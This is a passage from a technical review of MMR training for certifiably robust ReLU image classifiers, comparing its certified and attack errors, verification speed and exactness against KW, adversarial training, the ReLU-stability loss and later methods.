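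| Terms in the step | $d_B$ | $d_D$ |
|---|---|---|
| none (starting point) | 0.600 | 0.283 |
| region term only | 0.726 | 0.209 |
| decision term only | 0.528 | 0.384 |
| both | 0.655 | 0.316 |

In every row $d_D$ is the smaller distance, so it is the exact robustness radius. The region term alone enlarges the region but makes the prediction less robust. The decision term alone raises the radius most but shrinks the region, and repeating such steps could make $d_B$ the smaller distance. Using both terms increases both distances, but each by less than its own term would alone.

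### Penalising the nearest k hyperplanes

The minimum in $d_B$ picks out one hyperplane, so each training point moves only one region boundary per update, and once the nearest has moved away another takes its place. Croce and colleagues therefore penalise several of the nearest hyperplanes at once. They first wrote this version with plain sums, and Croce and Hein later restated it with averages:

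$$\frac{1}{k_B}\sum_{i=1}^{k_B}\max\Big(0,\,1-\frac{d_B^{\,i}(x)}{\gamma_B}\Big)+\frac{1}{k_D}\sum_{i=1}^{k_D}\max\Big(0,\,1-\frac{\overline{d_D^{\,i}}(x)}{\gamma_D}\Big).$$

Here $d_B^{\,i}(x)$ is the distance to the $i$-th closest of the hyperplanes that define $Q(x)$, and $\overline{d_D^{\,i}}(x)$ is the $i$-th smallest signed distance to a decision hyperplane. With $k_B=k_D=1$, the formula reduces to the original MMR.

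In the two-unit network, the boundaries are at distances 0.6 and 1. If $k_B=2$ and the threshold is 1, the hinges are 0.4 and 0, and the region term is their average, 0.2. Averaging keeps each term on the same scale when $k$ changes, whereas a plain sum would give the region term more weight when it covers more boundaries.

This version mainly speeds up training, since each update moves more hyperplanes. It also helps certificates that extend beyond $Q(x)$. A method that searches neighbouring regions has to cross the nearest boundary and then deal with the second nearest and so on, so it works better when all of them are far away. Other verifiers benefit too, because many of their bounds are tight only when most ReLUs are stable, which depends on every unit, not just the one closest to switching.

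### The objective and the training schedule

The regulariser supplements the usual classification loss and does not replace it. For $n$ training points, Croce and colleagues minimise

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\mathrm{CE}(f(x_i),y_i)+\lambda\;\mathrm{kMMR}(x_i)\Big),$$

where kMMR is the version with the $k$ nearest hyperplanes and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The cross-entropy CE is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the true class, after an exponential function has turned the scores into probabilities.

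Training on cross-entropy alone can lower the loss without making the network more robust. In the two-unit network with true class A, the score gap is 2 and the cross-entropy is $\ln(1+e^{-2})=0.127$. Doubling both scores reduces the cross-entropy to 0.018, but every hyperplane stays in place and the robustness radius is still 0.283. Under the combined objective, doubling the scores lowers only the cross-entropy term, and the MMR penalty stays at 1.117 until the hyperplanes move.

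Croce and colleagues trained their networks for 100 epochs (passes through the training data) in batches of 128 images. They used Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight, with a learning rate of 0.001 for most models. For $l_2$ robustness on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale images of clothing), they lowered the rate to $10^{-4}$ for MMR and $5\cdot10^{-5}$ for MMR with adversarial training. They divided the rate by ten for the last ten epochs.

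During training, the number of penalised region boundaries, $k_B$, falls linearly from 10% to 2% of the hidden units. In a network with 1,024 units, this is a drop from about 102 boundaries per image to about 20. Early updates therefore move many boundaries, and later ones concentrate on those that limit the certificate. The number of penalised decision boundaries, $k_D$, stays equal to the number of classes, so the penalty covers every rival class throughout.

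The weight $\lambda$ rises linearly from a tenth of its final value to the full value over the first ten epochs, so the network can begin learning to classify before the penalty reaches full strength. Croce and colleagues introduced both schedules because they made training more stable. Optimisation problems remained for one convolutional MNIST network, trained for $l_2$ robustness with MMR and adversarial training, so its reported results come from epoch 50.

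The researchers chose $\lambda$, $\gamma_B$ and $\gamma_D$ separately for every dataset and architecture by grid search, training a network for each combination of candidate values. The best values of $\gamma_B$ and $\gamma_D$ were equal to each other and usually 1.5 to 2 times $\epsilon$, the perturbation size at which they measured robust error. A threshold above $\epsilon$ makes sense because the hinge encourages points to reach the threshold but doesn't force them to. Many points fall short, but their distances can still exceed $\epsilon$. The penalty also applies only at training images, and the distances around test images may be smaller.

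Setting $\gamma_D$ below $\gamma_B$ puts more emphasis on enlarging the region. In practice, this produced more points with $d_D\le d_B$, for which the theorem gives the exact radius.

The code released with Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019) includes example settings. For a convolutional network on MNIST with $l_\infty$ perturbations, $\lambda$ is 0.5 and both thresholds are 0.2, twice the target $\epsilon$ of 0.1. For a network with one hidden layer on Fashion-MNIST, $\lambda$ is 1 and both thresholds are 0.15. In later experiments with an extended regulariser, Croce and Hein started with more boundaries and kept more of them, reducing $k_B$ from 20% to 5% of the hidden units. They found that the best thresholds were usually between one and two times $\epsilon$.

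Croce and colleagues trained two networks with 100 hidden units on 128 points in the plane, one with MMR and one without, and plotted the boundaries of all their linear regions. They did the same for networks with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST, using a flat slice of the 784-dimensional input space that passes through three training images from different classes. In both cases the regions are much larger with MMR.

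### Adding adversarial training

MMR+AT combines the regulariser with adversarial training. Half of each batch is clean images and the other half is adversarial examples found by PGD, whereas Mądry and colleagues trained only on perturbed inputs. An option in the released code sets the split, and both example commands for MMR+AT set it to 0.5.

PGD runs for 40 iterations on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and for 7 on two colour-image datasets, the German Traffic Sign benchmark and CIFAR-10. The step size is $2\epsilon$ divided by the number of iterations, so the steps can total twice the allowed radius, which lets the attack change direction along the way. Each step follows the sign of the gradient for $l_\infty$ and the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, for $l_2$.

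MMR uses the affine function around one input, so it can't account for a steeper slope in the next region. PGD evaluates the real network at each step and can cross region boundaries, so it may find a misclassification that the affine function doesn't predict. However, training on adversarial examples does not directly enlarge the regions.

Croce and colleagues do not specify in the paper whether the MMR penalty for the adversarial half of a batch uses distances from the perturbed image or from the original. The choice matters because a large region around the perturbed image is not the same as a large region around the original, where the certificate is later computed. Anyone reproducing MMR+AT has to get this detail from the released implementation of the regulariser.

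### When the decision hyperplane lies outside the region

The decision term always uses $\overline{d_D}$, even when its absolute value exceeds $d_B$ and the nearest point on the decision hyperplane may lie outside $Q(x)$. The distance is then a proxy with no guarantee, because the true radius can be smaller or larger.

Croce and colleagues still consider it "a good proxy" because its denominator, $\|V_y^{(L+1)}-V_s^{(L+1)}\|_q$, estimates the local cross-Lipschitz constant. The denominator is the slope of the gap between two class scores at $x$, and the constant is the steepest slope of that gap anywhere near $x$. The guarantee by Hein and Andriushchenko, described in the previous section, divides the score gap by this steepest slope. A network with a wide score gap and a gentle slope at $x$ therefore meets the conditions for robustness at $x$ itself, but the proxy becomes less accurate the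 more the slope increases nearby.

The decision term can fail badly, as it does for the one-input classifier from the previous section, whose scores are 1 and $3\,\sigma(z-0.5)$. At $x=0$ the hidden unit is off and $\overline{d_D}$ is infinite, so the decision term is zero even though the class changes at about $z=0.83$. Cross-entropy doesn't help either, because it has zero gradient with respect to the weights of a unit that is off. Only the region term has a nonzero gradient for these weights. With $\gamma_B=1$ it equals 0.5, and it falls to zero if training moves the unit's switching point from 0.5 to 1. The class then changes at about 1.33, so in this case moving a region boundary also moves the true decision boundary.

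### Training without the region term

To measure what the region term contributes, Croce and colleagues compared fully connected networks trained with only the decision term to networks trained with the full regulariser. They chose pairs with similar test error. Each network had either one or ten hidden layers and 1,024 hidden units in total.

For each network they report two averages over the first 1,000 test images. The first is the mean $l_2$ radius certified by the KW verifier. The second is an upper bound on the mean robustness radius, obtained with the Carlini-Wagner attack, which uses optimisation to search for the smallest $l_2$ perturbation that changes the class. Each cell below gives the result for the full regulariser, then for the decision term alone.

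| Dataset and hidden layers | Test error (%) | Mean certified radius | Upper bound from attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one | 1.51 / 0.93 | 0.69 / 0.35 | 1.69 / 1.69 |
| MNIST, ten | 1.87 / 1.21 | 0.48 / 0.20 | 1.48 / 1.62 |
| Traffic signs, one | 11.15 / 12.09 | 0.69 / 0.48 | 0.69 / 0.63 |
| Traffic signs, ten | 12.82 / 12.41 | 0.64 / 0.12 | 0.67 / 0.48 |
| Fashion-MNIST, one | 10.22 / 9.83 | 0.50 / 0.31 | 0.85 / 1.30 |
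| Fashion-MNIST, ten | 11.73 / 10.32 | 0.68 / 0.13 | 1.18 / 1.15 |

The full regulariser gives the larger certified radius in all six comparisons, by a factor of 1.4 to 2 with one hidden layer and 2.4 to 5.3 with ten. These radii come from the KW verifier rather than the two-distance theorem, so the region term does more than improve the result of the formula it was derived from.

The upper bounds show no such pattern, as the full regulariser gives a higher one in three comparisons, a lower one in two, and an equal one on MNIST with one hidden layer. In that MNIST pair, the mean robustness radius is between 0.69 and 1.69 with the full regulariser and between 0.35 and 1.69 without the region term. These ranges overlap, so the network trained without the region term could be just as robust but harder to certify. The same holds for the other MNIST pair and both Fashion-MNIST pairs.

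The result is stronger on traffic signs. With one hidden layer, the network trained with the full regulariser has a mean certified radius of 0.69, while the attack succeeds against the network trained without the region term at a mean radius of 0.63. With ten layers, the figures are 0.64 and 0.48. At both depths, the region term made the network provably more robust on average over these images.

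The decision term alone gives a lower test error than the full regulariser in five of the six pairs. On MNIST with one hidden layer, the full regulariser leads to about 60% more mistakes, and on Fashion-MNIST with ten layers, its error is 1.4 percentage points higher. Some of the gain in certified radius may therefore come from giving up accuracy. That can't explain the gain in the traffic-sign pair with one hidden layer, where the full regulariser also has the lower test error.

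## How robust are the trained networks, and why can other verifiers certify them?

Croce and colleagues trained networks with MMR on four image datasets, then counted the test points that attacks could break and those that verifiers could certify. For their main results, they used the KW and MIP verifiers rather than the region certificate given by the two-distance theorem, because KW generally proves larger radii, even on networks trained with MMR. The experiments therefore test whether a regulariser derived from one certificate also helps other verifiers.

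### Networks, training schemes and measurements

The datasets are MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, the German Traffic Sign benchmark and CIFAR-10. One architecture is a fully connected network with a single hidden layer of 1,024 units. The other is a small convolutional network with two convolutional layers of 16 and 32 filters, followed by a dense layer of 100 units. Croce and colleagues left out the fully connected network on CIFAR-10 because it classifies those images poorly. They tested the remaining seven combinations of dataset and architecture in both $l_\infty$ and $l_2$, which makes fourteen comparisons.

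They compared six training schemes: plain training on cross-entropy, AT, KW, MMR, MMR+AT, and the ReLU-stability loss (RS loss) from *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018). They had no code for the RS loss, so they copied its published results, which cover only the convolutional network for the $l_\infty$ norm on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

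For $l_\infty$, robustness was measured on the first 1,000 test images. A point counts as certified if KW or the MIP solver proves it robust, with a limit of 120 seconds per point for the MIP solver. It counts towards the attack error if PGD, the MIP solver or an attack designed for ReLU networks finds an adversarial example. For $l_2$, the MIP solver ran out of time on almost every point, so the evaluation used KW alone, which made it possible to cover the full test sets.

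The table gives the $l_\infty$ results for the convolutional network. Each cell lists the clean, attack and certified errors in per cent.

| Training | MNIST, $\epsilon=0.1$ | Fashion-MNIST, $\epsilon=0.1$ | Traffic signs, $\epsilon=4/255$ | CIFAR-10, $\epsilon=2/255$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain | 0.91 / 74.0 / 100 | 9.5 / 96.0 / 100 | 7.1 / 63.0 / 99.5 | 24.6 / 91.0 / 100 |
| AT | 0.82 / 3.0 / 100 | 11.5 / 21.5 / 73.0 | 6.8 / 29.5 / 81.0 | 27.0 / 52.5 / 88.5 |
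| KW | 1.26 / 4.4 / 4.4 | 21.7 / 32.4 / 32.4 | 15.6 / 36.1 / 36.6 | 38.9 / 46.6 / 48.0 |
| RS loss | 1.32 / 4.9 / 5.7 | – | – | 38.9 / 50.1 / 54.1 |
| MMR | 1.65 / 6.0 / 6.0 | 14.5 / 33.2 / 33.6 | 13.3 / 49.5 / 49.6 | 34.6 / 57.5 / 61.0 |
| MMR+AT | 1.19 / 3.6 / 3.6 | 14.5 / 26.6 / 30.7 | 14.9 / 38.3 / 38.4 | 35.4 / 47.9 / 54.2 |

### Comparison with adversarial training

On MNIST, attacks break the adversarially trained network on only 3.0% of the images, but the verifiers certify none, so its robust test error could be anywhere from 3% to 100%. For MMR+AT, the lower and upper bounds are both 3.6%, so that is its robust test error on those 1,000 images. Newer verifiers have not solved the problem for adversarially trained networks. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) ran a modern verifier for 1,000 seconds per image on a larger convolutional network trained with PGD, and it certified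 none of the first ten images on any dataset.

Networks that are easier to certify can have higher attack and clean errors. On traffic signs, attacks succeed on 38.3% of the images with MMR+AT and 29.5% with AT, and the clean error with MMR+AT is more than double that with AT. MMR+AT has the lower certified error in all fourteen comparisons, but AT has the lower attack error in ten. The abstract by Croce and colleagues describes MMR as improving on adversarial training in both kinds of bound, which overstates the results for attack error. The results prove that MMR+AT is more robust than AT in only one comparison, the fully connected network on traffic signs in $l_2$, where the certified error of MMR+AT (32.1%) is below the attack error of AT (33.1%).

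The advantage over plain training is much clearer. In twelve of the fourteen comparisons, the certified error of MMR+AT is below the attack error of the plain network, so a better attack or verifier could not change which network is more robust. The exceptions are the convolutional networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 in $l_2$.

Adding adversarial training to MMR also reduces the certified error on every dataset in the table above, by between 2.4 and 11.2 percentage points.

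### Comparison with KW

In the convolutional $l_\infty$ results, MMR+AT has lower certified error on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, while KW has lower certified error on traffic signs and CIFAR-10. With fully connected networks, KW has lower certified error on all three datasets, for example 10.9% against 14.1% on MNIST. Croce and colleagues nevertheless judge MMR+AT better overall in $l_\infty$. The evidence for this is clean error, which is lower with MMR+AT in all seven comparisons. On Fashion-MNIST, for example, the convolutional networks have clean errors of 14.5% with MMR+AT and 21.7% with KW.

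In $l_2$, KW has the lower certified error in six of seven comparisons. Each cell below gives the attack error and the certified error.

| Dataset and network | $\epsilon$ | KW | MMR+AT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 0.3 | 2.4 / 5.2 | 3.8 / 6.4 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.3 | 2.2 / 6.0 | 4.6 / 9.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | 0.3 | 17.2 / 22.7 | 19.7 / 23.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 0.3 | 18.5 / 21.7 | 26.2 / 39.1 |
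| Traffic signs, fully connected | 0.2 | 16.9 / 31.2 | 29.7 / 32.1 |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 0.2 | 28.7 / 34.7 | 32.1 / 33.2 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.1 | 43.9 / 49.0 | 43.9 / 53.3 |

Croce and colleagues expected this, since the only verifier they could use for $l_2$ computes the bound that KW training optimises. That is surely part of the explanation, but it can't explain the attack errors, which don't depend on KW's bound. KW has the lower attack error in six of the seven comparisons and ties in the other. One of the six is doubtful, because the 16.9% attack error for the fully connected traffic-sign network is barely above its clean error of 16.8%, so the attack may have failed. The other five suggest that KW training also made the networks harder to attack in $l_2$.

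MMR does better in a separate $l_2$ experiment. Croce and colleagues selected networks with a clean error similar to that of plain training, tuned KW's training radius with the same aim, and measured the mean certified radius over 1,000 images. With one hidden layer on traffic signs, MMR reaches 0.69 and KW 0.35. Attacks break the KW network at a mean radius of 0.63, which is below MMR's certified mean, so the MMR network is provably more robust on average. With ten hidden layers on MNIST, KW does better, with 0.75 against 0.48 for MMR. The two methods differ little on the convolutional networks, with 0.38 for MMR and 0.32 for KW on MNIST, and 0.16 for both on CIFAR-10.

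### Why distant region boundaries help other verifiers

A ReLU is unstable if its boundary cuts through the ball of radius $\epsilon$ around $x$. If $d_B(x)\ge\epsilon$, the whole ball lies inside $Q(x)$, so every ReLU is stable.

The two-unit network from the earlier sections illustrates a verifier's task. At $x=(1,1)$ its units receive inputs of 5 and 3, and both have weight vectors with an $l_1$ norm of 7. An $l_\infty$ perturbation of size $\epsilon$ can therefore change each unit's input by up to $7\epsilon$.

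| $\epsilon$ | Range of $h_1$ | Range of $h_2$ | Unstable ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.2 to 7.8 | 0.2 to 5.8 | none |
| 0.5 | 1.5 to 8.5 | −0.5 to 6.5 | the second |

At $\epsilon=0.4$ the verifier can replace both ReLUs with the identity function, and the problem becomes a linear one. At 0.5 it has to represent both states of the second unit. Tjeng and colleagues do this with a variable $a$ that is 0 when the unit is off and 1 when it is on. If $h$ is the unit's input, $y$ its output, and $l<0<u$ are bounds on $h$, the constraints are

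$$y\ge h,\qquad y\ge 0,\qquad y\le h-l(1-a),\qquad y\le u\,a,\qquad a\in\{0,1\}.$$

The constraints force $y=h$ when $a=1$ and $y=0$ when $a=0$. The solver first lets $a$ take any value between 0 and 1, which gives a linear program. If the result is inconclusive, the solver branches by solving one problem with $a=0$ and another with $a=1$. With $U$ unstable ReLUs there are up to $2^U$ combinations, so each ReLU that becomes stable halves the worst-case search, a multiplicative reduction that *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) points out.

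The KW verifier benefits for a related reason, since it adds error only at unstable ReLUs. The triangle it puts around each one reaches above the true output by as much as $-ul/(u-l)$. In the example at $\epsilon=0.5$ this error is $3.25/7\approx0.46$, and later layers can amplify it.

Tjeng and colleagues found that verification time depends more on the number of unstable ReLUs than on the total number of ReLUs. They verified two MNIST networks with the same convolutional architecture and 4,804 ReLUs each, at $\epsilon=0.1$. The KW-trained network had 121 unstable ReLUs on average and took 3.5 seconds per image, while the adversarially trained one had 546 and took 136 seconds. This difference is far smaller than in the worst case, where 425 additional unstable ReLUs would multiply the work by $2^{425}$. The KW-trained network was also easier to verify because bounds on the class scores ruled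 out 6.6 of the nine rival classes on average, compared with 3.1 for the adversarially trained network.

The number of unstable ReLUs is an imperfect guide to how hard an image is to verify. Xiao and colleagues found that some images with few unstable ReLUs still took a long time, and *SART* (2026) argues that an exact verifier does not need a separate yes-or-no variable for each unstable ReLU.

### How much faster MIP verification becomes

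To measure the effect on the MIP verifier, Croce and colleagues trained convolutional MNIST networks with both thresholds at 0.15 and several values of the weight $\lambda$, then ran the solver on 1,000 points at $\epsilon=0.1$. On the plain network ($\lambda=0$), the solver took almost 2,000 minutes and certified at most about 1% of the points. On the networks trained with MMR, it took between 35 and 79 minutes, and Croce and colleagues report that it certified 99.3% to 100% of the points. This share must include points where the solver found an adversarial example, since they use it to describe how closely the two error bounds agree.

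The time for the plain network is close to the maximum of 2,000 minutes, which is two minutes for each of the 1,000 points. Without the limit it would have taken longer, so the true speed-up is at least as large as the measured one. The solver also failed to find adversarial examples for this network. Its attack error was 1%, although the attacks in the main experiments broke a plain convolutional network on 74% of the points.

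Increasing $\lambda$ up to 2 shortened the verification runs. At 3 the classifier became less robust and verification slowed down again. The test did not include an adversarially trained network, but the instructions that Croce and colleagues published with their code suggest that one would take longer to verify. According to the instructions, 100 images should take about six minutes on the MMR+AT network for MNIST, but for plain or adversarially trained networks they recommend trying only five.

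Stable ReLUs may not be the whole explanation. Croce and colleagues also observed that MMR makes the convolutional filters sparse, with many weights near zero, and suggested that this helps both verifiers. Sparse weights reduce the number of variables in the solver's linear programs. The timing test varies only $\lambda$, so it can't separate the two effects.

### The ReLU-stability loss

Xiao and colleagues separated the effects of these measures by adding them one at a time to an adversarially trained MNIST network with the same convolutional architecture. They first made the network sparse by adding an $l_1$ penalty on the weights and removing weights below 0.001. They then added ReLU pruning, which removes the nonlinearity from units that are on, or off, for more than 90% of the training images, and finally the RS loss.

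| Training, $\epsilon=0.1$ | Clean error (%) | Certified error (%) | Unstable ReLUs | Mean solve time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT alone | 0.83 | 81.0 | 1,518 | 2,970 |
| + $l_1$ penalty | 1.00 | 17.8 | 505 | 22.0 |
| + removal of small weights | 1.01 | 10.9 | 503 | 11.7 |
| + ReLU pruning | 1.06 | 8.4 | 278 | 6.4 |
| + RS loss | 1.32 | 5.7 | 101 | 0.5 |

The first row covers only 100 images with an hour for each, and the others cover the full test set with 120 seconds per image. Removing small weights almost halved the solve time without changing the number of unstable ReLUs, so sparsity itself speeds up solving. The RS loss then made solving 13 times faster. The solve time excludes computing the bounds and setting up the program, which took 9.6 seconds before the RS loss and 5.0 after. When these steps are included, the speedup from the RS loss is about threefold.

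The RS loss works on the bounds $l$ and $u$ of each ReLU's input. A ReLU is stable when both have the same sign, but a sign has no useful gradient, so Xiao and colleagues use the smooth function

$$-\tanh(1+u\,l),$$

which is close to $-1$ when the bounds are far from zero on the same side and close to $+1$ when they are far from zero on opposite sides. The bounds come from interval arithmetic, which passes the range of every value from one layer to the next.

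For a first-layer unit this is closely related to MMR. If the unit has weights $w$ and its boundary is at $l_\infty$ distance $d$ from $x$, then

$$u\,l=\|w\|_1^2\,(d^2-\epsilon^2).$$

Both methods therefore push $d$ up, but the RS loss also depends on the size of the weights. In the two-unit example at $\epsilon=0.5$, the second unit has $ul=-3.25$ and an RS loss of 0.98. Halving its weights and offset changes the loss to $-0.19$, although the unit is as unstable as before. This rescaling does not change MMR's region term.

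In deeper layers, the RS loss and MMR make opposite errors. The RS loss uses interval arithmetic, which covers the whole ball, including places where earlier ReLUs switch, but overestimates the ranges, so the loss also penalises some stable units. MMR uses the affine function at $x$, which is exact inside $Q(x)$ but can miss a ReLU that switches only beyond the region's boundary. The RS loss has no term for the margin between classes and relies on adversarial training for that.

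On MNIST, the certified error is 3.6% with MMR+AT and 5.7% with the RS loss. The certified error and the attack error coincide for the MMR+AT network and are almost equal for the RS network. Croce and colleagues emphasise a gap of 0.8 points in the RS results of Xiao and colleagues, but they took the attack error of 4.9% from PGD alone. The MIP solver found more adversarial examples and raised it to 5.6%. The RS network is about as easy to verify as the MMR+AT network, but less robust.

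Xiao and colleagues verified the full test set, while Croce and colleagues verified only the first 1,000 images. But Xiao and colleagues also trained a larger network with the RS loss and verified it on those 1,000 images, which allows a fairer comparison. Both bounds were 4.4%, so MMR+AT is still ahead on MNIST, with a smaller network.

On CIFAR-10 the certified errors are almost equal, 54.2% for MMR+AT and 54.1% for the RS loss, and MMR+AT has the lower clean error. But Xiao and colleagues report a control network trained with adversarial training, the sparsity measures and ReLU pruning, without the RS loss. Its clean error is 35.4% and its certified error is 54.5%, practically the same as MMR+AT. The first 1,000 images may also be slightly easier than the rest. Tjeng and colleagues verified a KW-trained network on the full set and found a certified error of 50.2%. The KW-trained network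 in the main table, which has the same architecture and nearly the same clean error, had a certified error of 48.0% on the first 1,000 images. On this dataset there is no evidence that MMR+AT does better than adversarial training combined with simple pruning.

### Later methods that keep neurons stable

Computing bounds during training takes time, and the bounds depend on a fixed $\epsilon$. *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) avoids computing them. For each training image, the method searches the allowed ball for a perturbed copy on which the hidden units behave as differently as possible, much as PGD searches for a high loss. Training then increases the cosine similarity between the ReLU inputs for the original image and those for the perturbed copy in each layer.

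The MNIST networks were trained at $\epsilon=0.3$ and verified on 1,000 images with $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN, which combines linear relaxations with branching. On the largest network, with 1.9 million parameters, the verifier certified 46.3% of the images at $\epsilon=0.2$, compared with 1.5% when the network was trained with the RS loss. Combining the two training methods raised the RS figure by 87 percentage points. At $\epsilon=0.3$, the verifier certified no images within two minutes per image, even though 52.5% of the ReLUs were stable. In a network this large, the remaining unstable ReLUs evidently still leave too many cases to search.

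Han and Kim (2025), in *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, replace some ReLUs with linear functions. They choose ReLUs that are often unstable and have the widest ranges and largest outgoing weights, since these cause the largest relaxation errors. They stabilise the remaining ReLUs with a "slope loss", which pushes the slope of the upper edge of an unstable ReLU's triangle, $u/(u-l)$, towards 0 or 1. This slope is near 1 for a unit that is almost always on and near 0 for one that is almost always off.

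They compared this loss with the RS loss on a convolutional CIFAR-10 network at $\epsilon=2/255$, holding the choice of replaced ReLUs fixed. Beyond a certain point, greater stability mainly made verification faster. The slope loss reduced the share of unstable ReLUs from 5.8% to 2.9% and the mean verification time from 38 to 27 seconds, but the share of certified images rose only from 49.7% to 50.6%, and clean accuracy fell by 2.4 percentage points.

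The full method had a larger effect on a network with 17 million parameters. After adversarial training alone, the verifier certified 0.2% of the images. With the replaced ReLUs, the slope loss and sparser weights, it certified 51.4%, but accuracy under a PGD attack fell from 74.1% to 55.8%. MMR+AT makes the same trade-off on traffic signs with a much smaller network. On MNIST, the verifier certified 81.8% of images with the full method and 95.3% with an earlier way of choosing ReLUs combined with the RS loss.

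Tsay (2026), in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, extends the idea beyond classification to networks that stand in for a complicated function inside a larger optimisation problem. The problem has no classes and no small ball around an input, but the solver still needs a binary variable for each ReLU that can switch on or off within the input domain. One of Tsay's regularisers penalises these unstable neurons, another the width of the bounds, and another the error of the linear relaxation at the training points. Together they reduced solve times by up to four orders of magnitude.

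### Limits of the 2019 experiments

The networks are small, and plain training leaves the convolutional one with a clean error of 24.6% on CIFAR-10, which Croce and colleagues attribute to its shallow architecture. The main MMR experiments also use small perturbations, with $l_\infty$ sizes of at most 0.1 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10. Xiao and colleagues also tested 0.2 and 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, where the RS loss raised the share of certified images from 7.1% to 20.3%.

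With 1,000 test images, some differences are within sampling error. On MNIST, MMR+AT beats KW by eight images. A certified error near 54% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, not counting variation between training runs.

Tuning was also unequal, because Croce and colleagues tuned MMR for every dataset and architecture but set KW's training radius to the test $\epsilon$ in the main experiments. Mao and colleagues found that unequal tuning was a general problem in later research on certified training. When they tuned the older methods properly, much of the reported advantage of the newer ones disappeared. Different settings could therefore shift the close results between MMR+AT and KW in either direction. But the gap in certified error between MMR+AT and adversarial training, 3.6% against 100% on MNIST, is far too large for tuning or sampling to explain.

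## How tight is the certificate, and does searching neighbouring regions improve it?

Croce and colleagues assessed how tight the two-distance theorem is by comparing its radius with the one KW certifies on the same fully connected networks, which were trained for $l_2$ robustness.

### Certified radii from the theorem and from KW

Each cell below gives the mean certified $l_2$ radius with MMR, then with MMR+AT. The theorem's distances account for the limits on pixel values. The last column adds a search of up to five neighbouring regions, described further down.

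| Dataset and hidden layers | KW | Theorem | Theorem with neighbouring regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one | 0.69 / 0.70 | 0.22 / 0.25 | 0.29 / 0.33 |
| MNIST, ten | 0.48 / 0.40 | 0.31 / 0.21 | 0.33 / 0.26 |
| Traffic signs, one | 0.69 / 0.72 | 0.69 / 0.72 | 0.69 / 0.72 |
| Traffic signs, ten | 0.64 / 0.64 | 0.63 / 0.63 | 0.63 / 0.63 |
| Fashion-MNIST, one | 0.50 / 0.66 | 0.30 / 0.33 | 0.41 / 0.42 |
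| Fashion-MNIST, ten | 0.68 / 0.67 | 0.56 / 0.53 | 0.64 / 0.60 |

On traffic signs, the theorem certifies as much or almost as much as KW. On MNIST with one hidden layer and MMR, it certifies about a third of KW's radius. The Carlini-Wagner attack shows that this network's mean robustness radius is at most 1.69, so the theorem certifies between 13% and 32% of the true mean. For the matching Fashion-MNIST network, the share is between 35% and 60%.

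KW does at least as well in every row because it certifies every radius that the theorem certifies, ignoring the pixel limits. If a ball around $x$ has a radius smaller than both $d_B$ and $d_D$, it lies inside $Q(x)$, so no ReLU switches in it. The input of each first-layer unit is an affine function of the image, so KW computes its range exactly. These ranges show that every first-layer ReLU is stable, so KW needs no triangles. The inputs of the second-layer units are then affine as well, and KW's ranges for them are also exact. The same holds for each later layer up to the class scores, where KW's bounds show that the predicted class stays ahead. KW may also certify larger balls, whereas the theorem certifies nothing beyond the first region boundary.

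### How often the radius is exact

The theorem gives the exact radius when $d_D\le d_B$, that is, when the network is affine from the image to the nearest tie between classes. The table shows how often this happens on the test set. The last column shows how much larger the exact radius is than KW's bound, averaged over the points where the MMR network's exact radius is known.

| Dataset and network | Exact with MMR (%) | Exact with plain training (%) | Excess over KW's bound (%) |
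|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 0.20 | 0.02 | 14.1 |
| MNIST, ten hidden layers | 0.06 | 0.02 | – |
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.00 | 0.00 | – |
| Traffic signs, one hidden layer | 99.7 | 1.12 | 0.6 |
| Traffic signs, ten hidden layers | 94.9 | 0.14 | 0.7 |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 0.00 | 0.00 | – |
| Fashion-MNIST, one hidden layer | 11.2 | 0.37 | 6.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ten hidden layers | 9.9 | 0.04 | 7.3 |
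| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 0.09 | 0.00 | – |

For the network with one hidden layer trained on traffic signs, Croce and colleagues report exact radii for 12,596 of 12,630 test points. This is 99.7%, although their table prints 99.97%. The network behaves like a linear classifier around almost every test image, yet its test error (11.2%) is lower than the plain network's (12.3%).

The convolutional networks almost never meet the condition. On MNIST they have 4,804 ReLUs, compared with 1,024 in the fully connected networks, so $d_B$ is the minimum of almost five times as many distances.

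The excess over KW in the last column probably comes from the pixel limits, which increase some of the theorem's distances. The argument that KW certifies at least as much as the theorem does not account for these limits.

### Testing an attack against exact radii

Researchers often use the Carlini-Wagner attack to estimate robustness, but they usually can't check how close its perturbations are to the smallest possible ones. For the traffic-sign network, the theorem gives the smallest possible size at 12,596 points. The attack's perturbation was at least 10% too large at 2,330 of them (18.5%) and at least 20% too large at 1,145 (9.1%). In the worst case it was 235% too large. These points should have been easy for an attack, because the class scores are affine all the way to the nearest adversarial example. The attack took 16,327 seconds, while computing the theorem's radii took 1,701 seconds.

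Jordan and colleagues found a larger discrepancy on MNIST digits with GeoCert, an exact search explained below. GeoCert's minimal $l_2$ perturbations were on average 31.6% smaller than those from the Carlini-Wagner attack. Upper bounds from this attack, such as the mean of 1.69 for MNIST, may therefore be well above the true radius. If so, the theorem's bound is tighter than the lowest estimates above suggest.

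### Is the certificate trivial in practice?

For fully connected networks on traffic signs, the mean certified radius is at least 0.63, which is close to the true radius and more than three times the perturbation size of 0.2 in the main experiments. Liu and colleagues were therefore wrong, for these networks, to call the theorem's certified bounds trivial in practice because the polytopes are so small. Their own certifier replaces the linear region with a relaxed linear bound.

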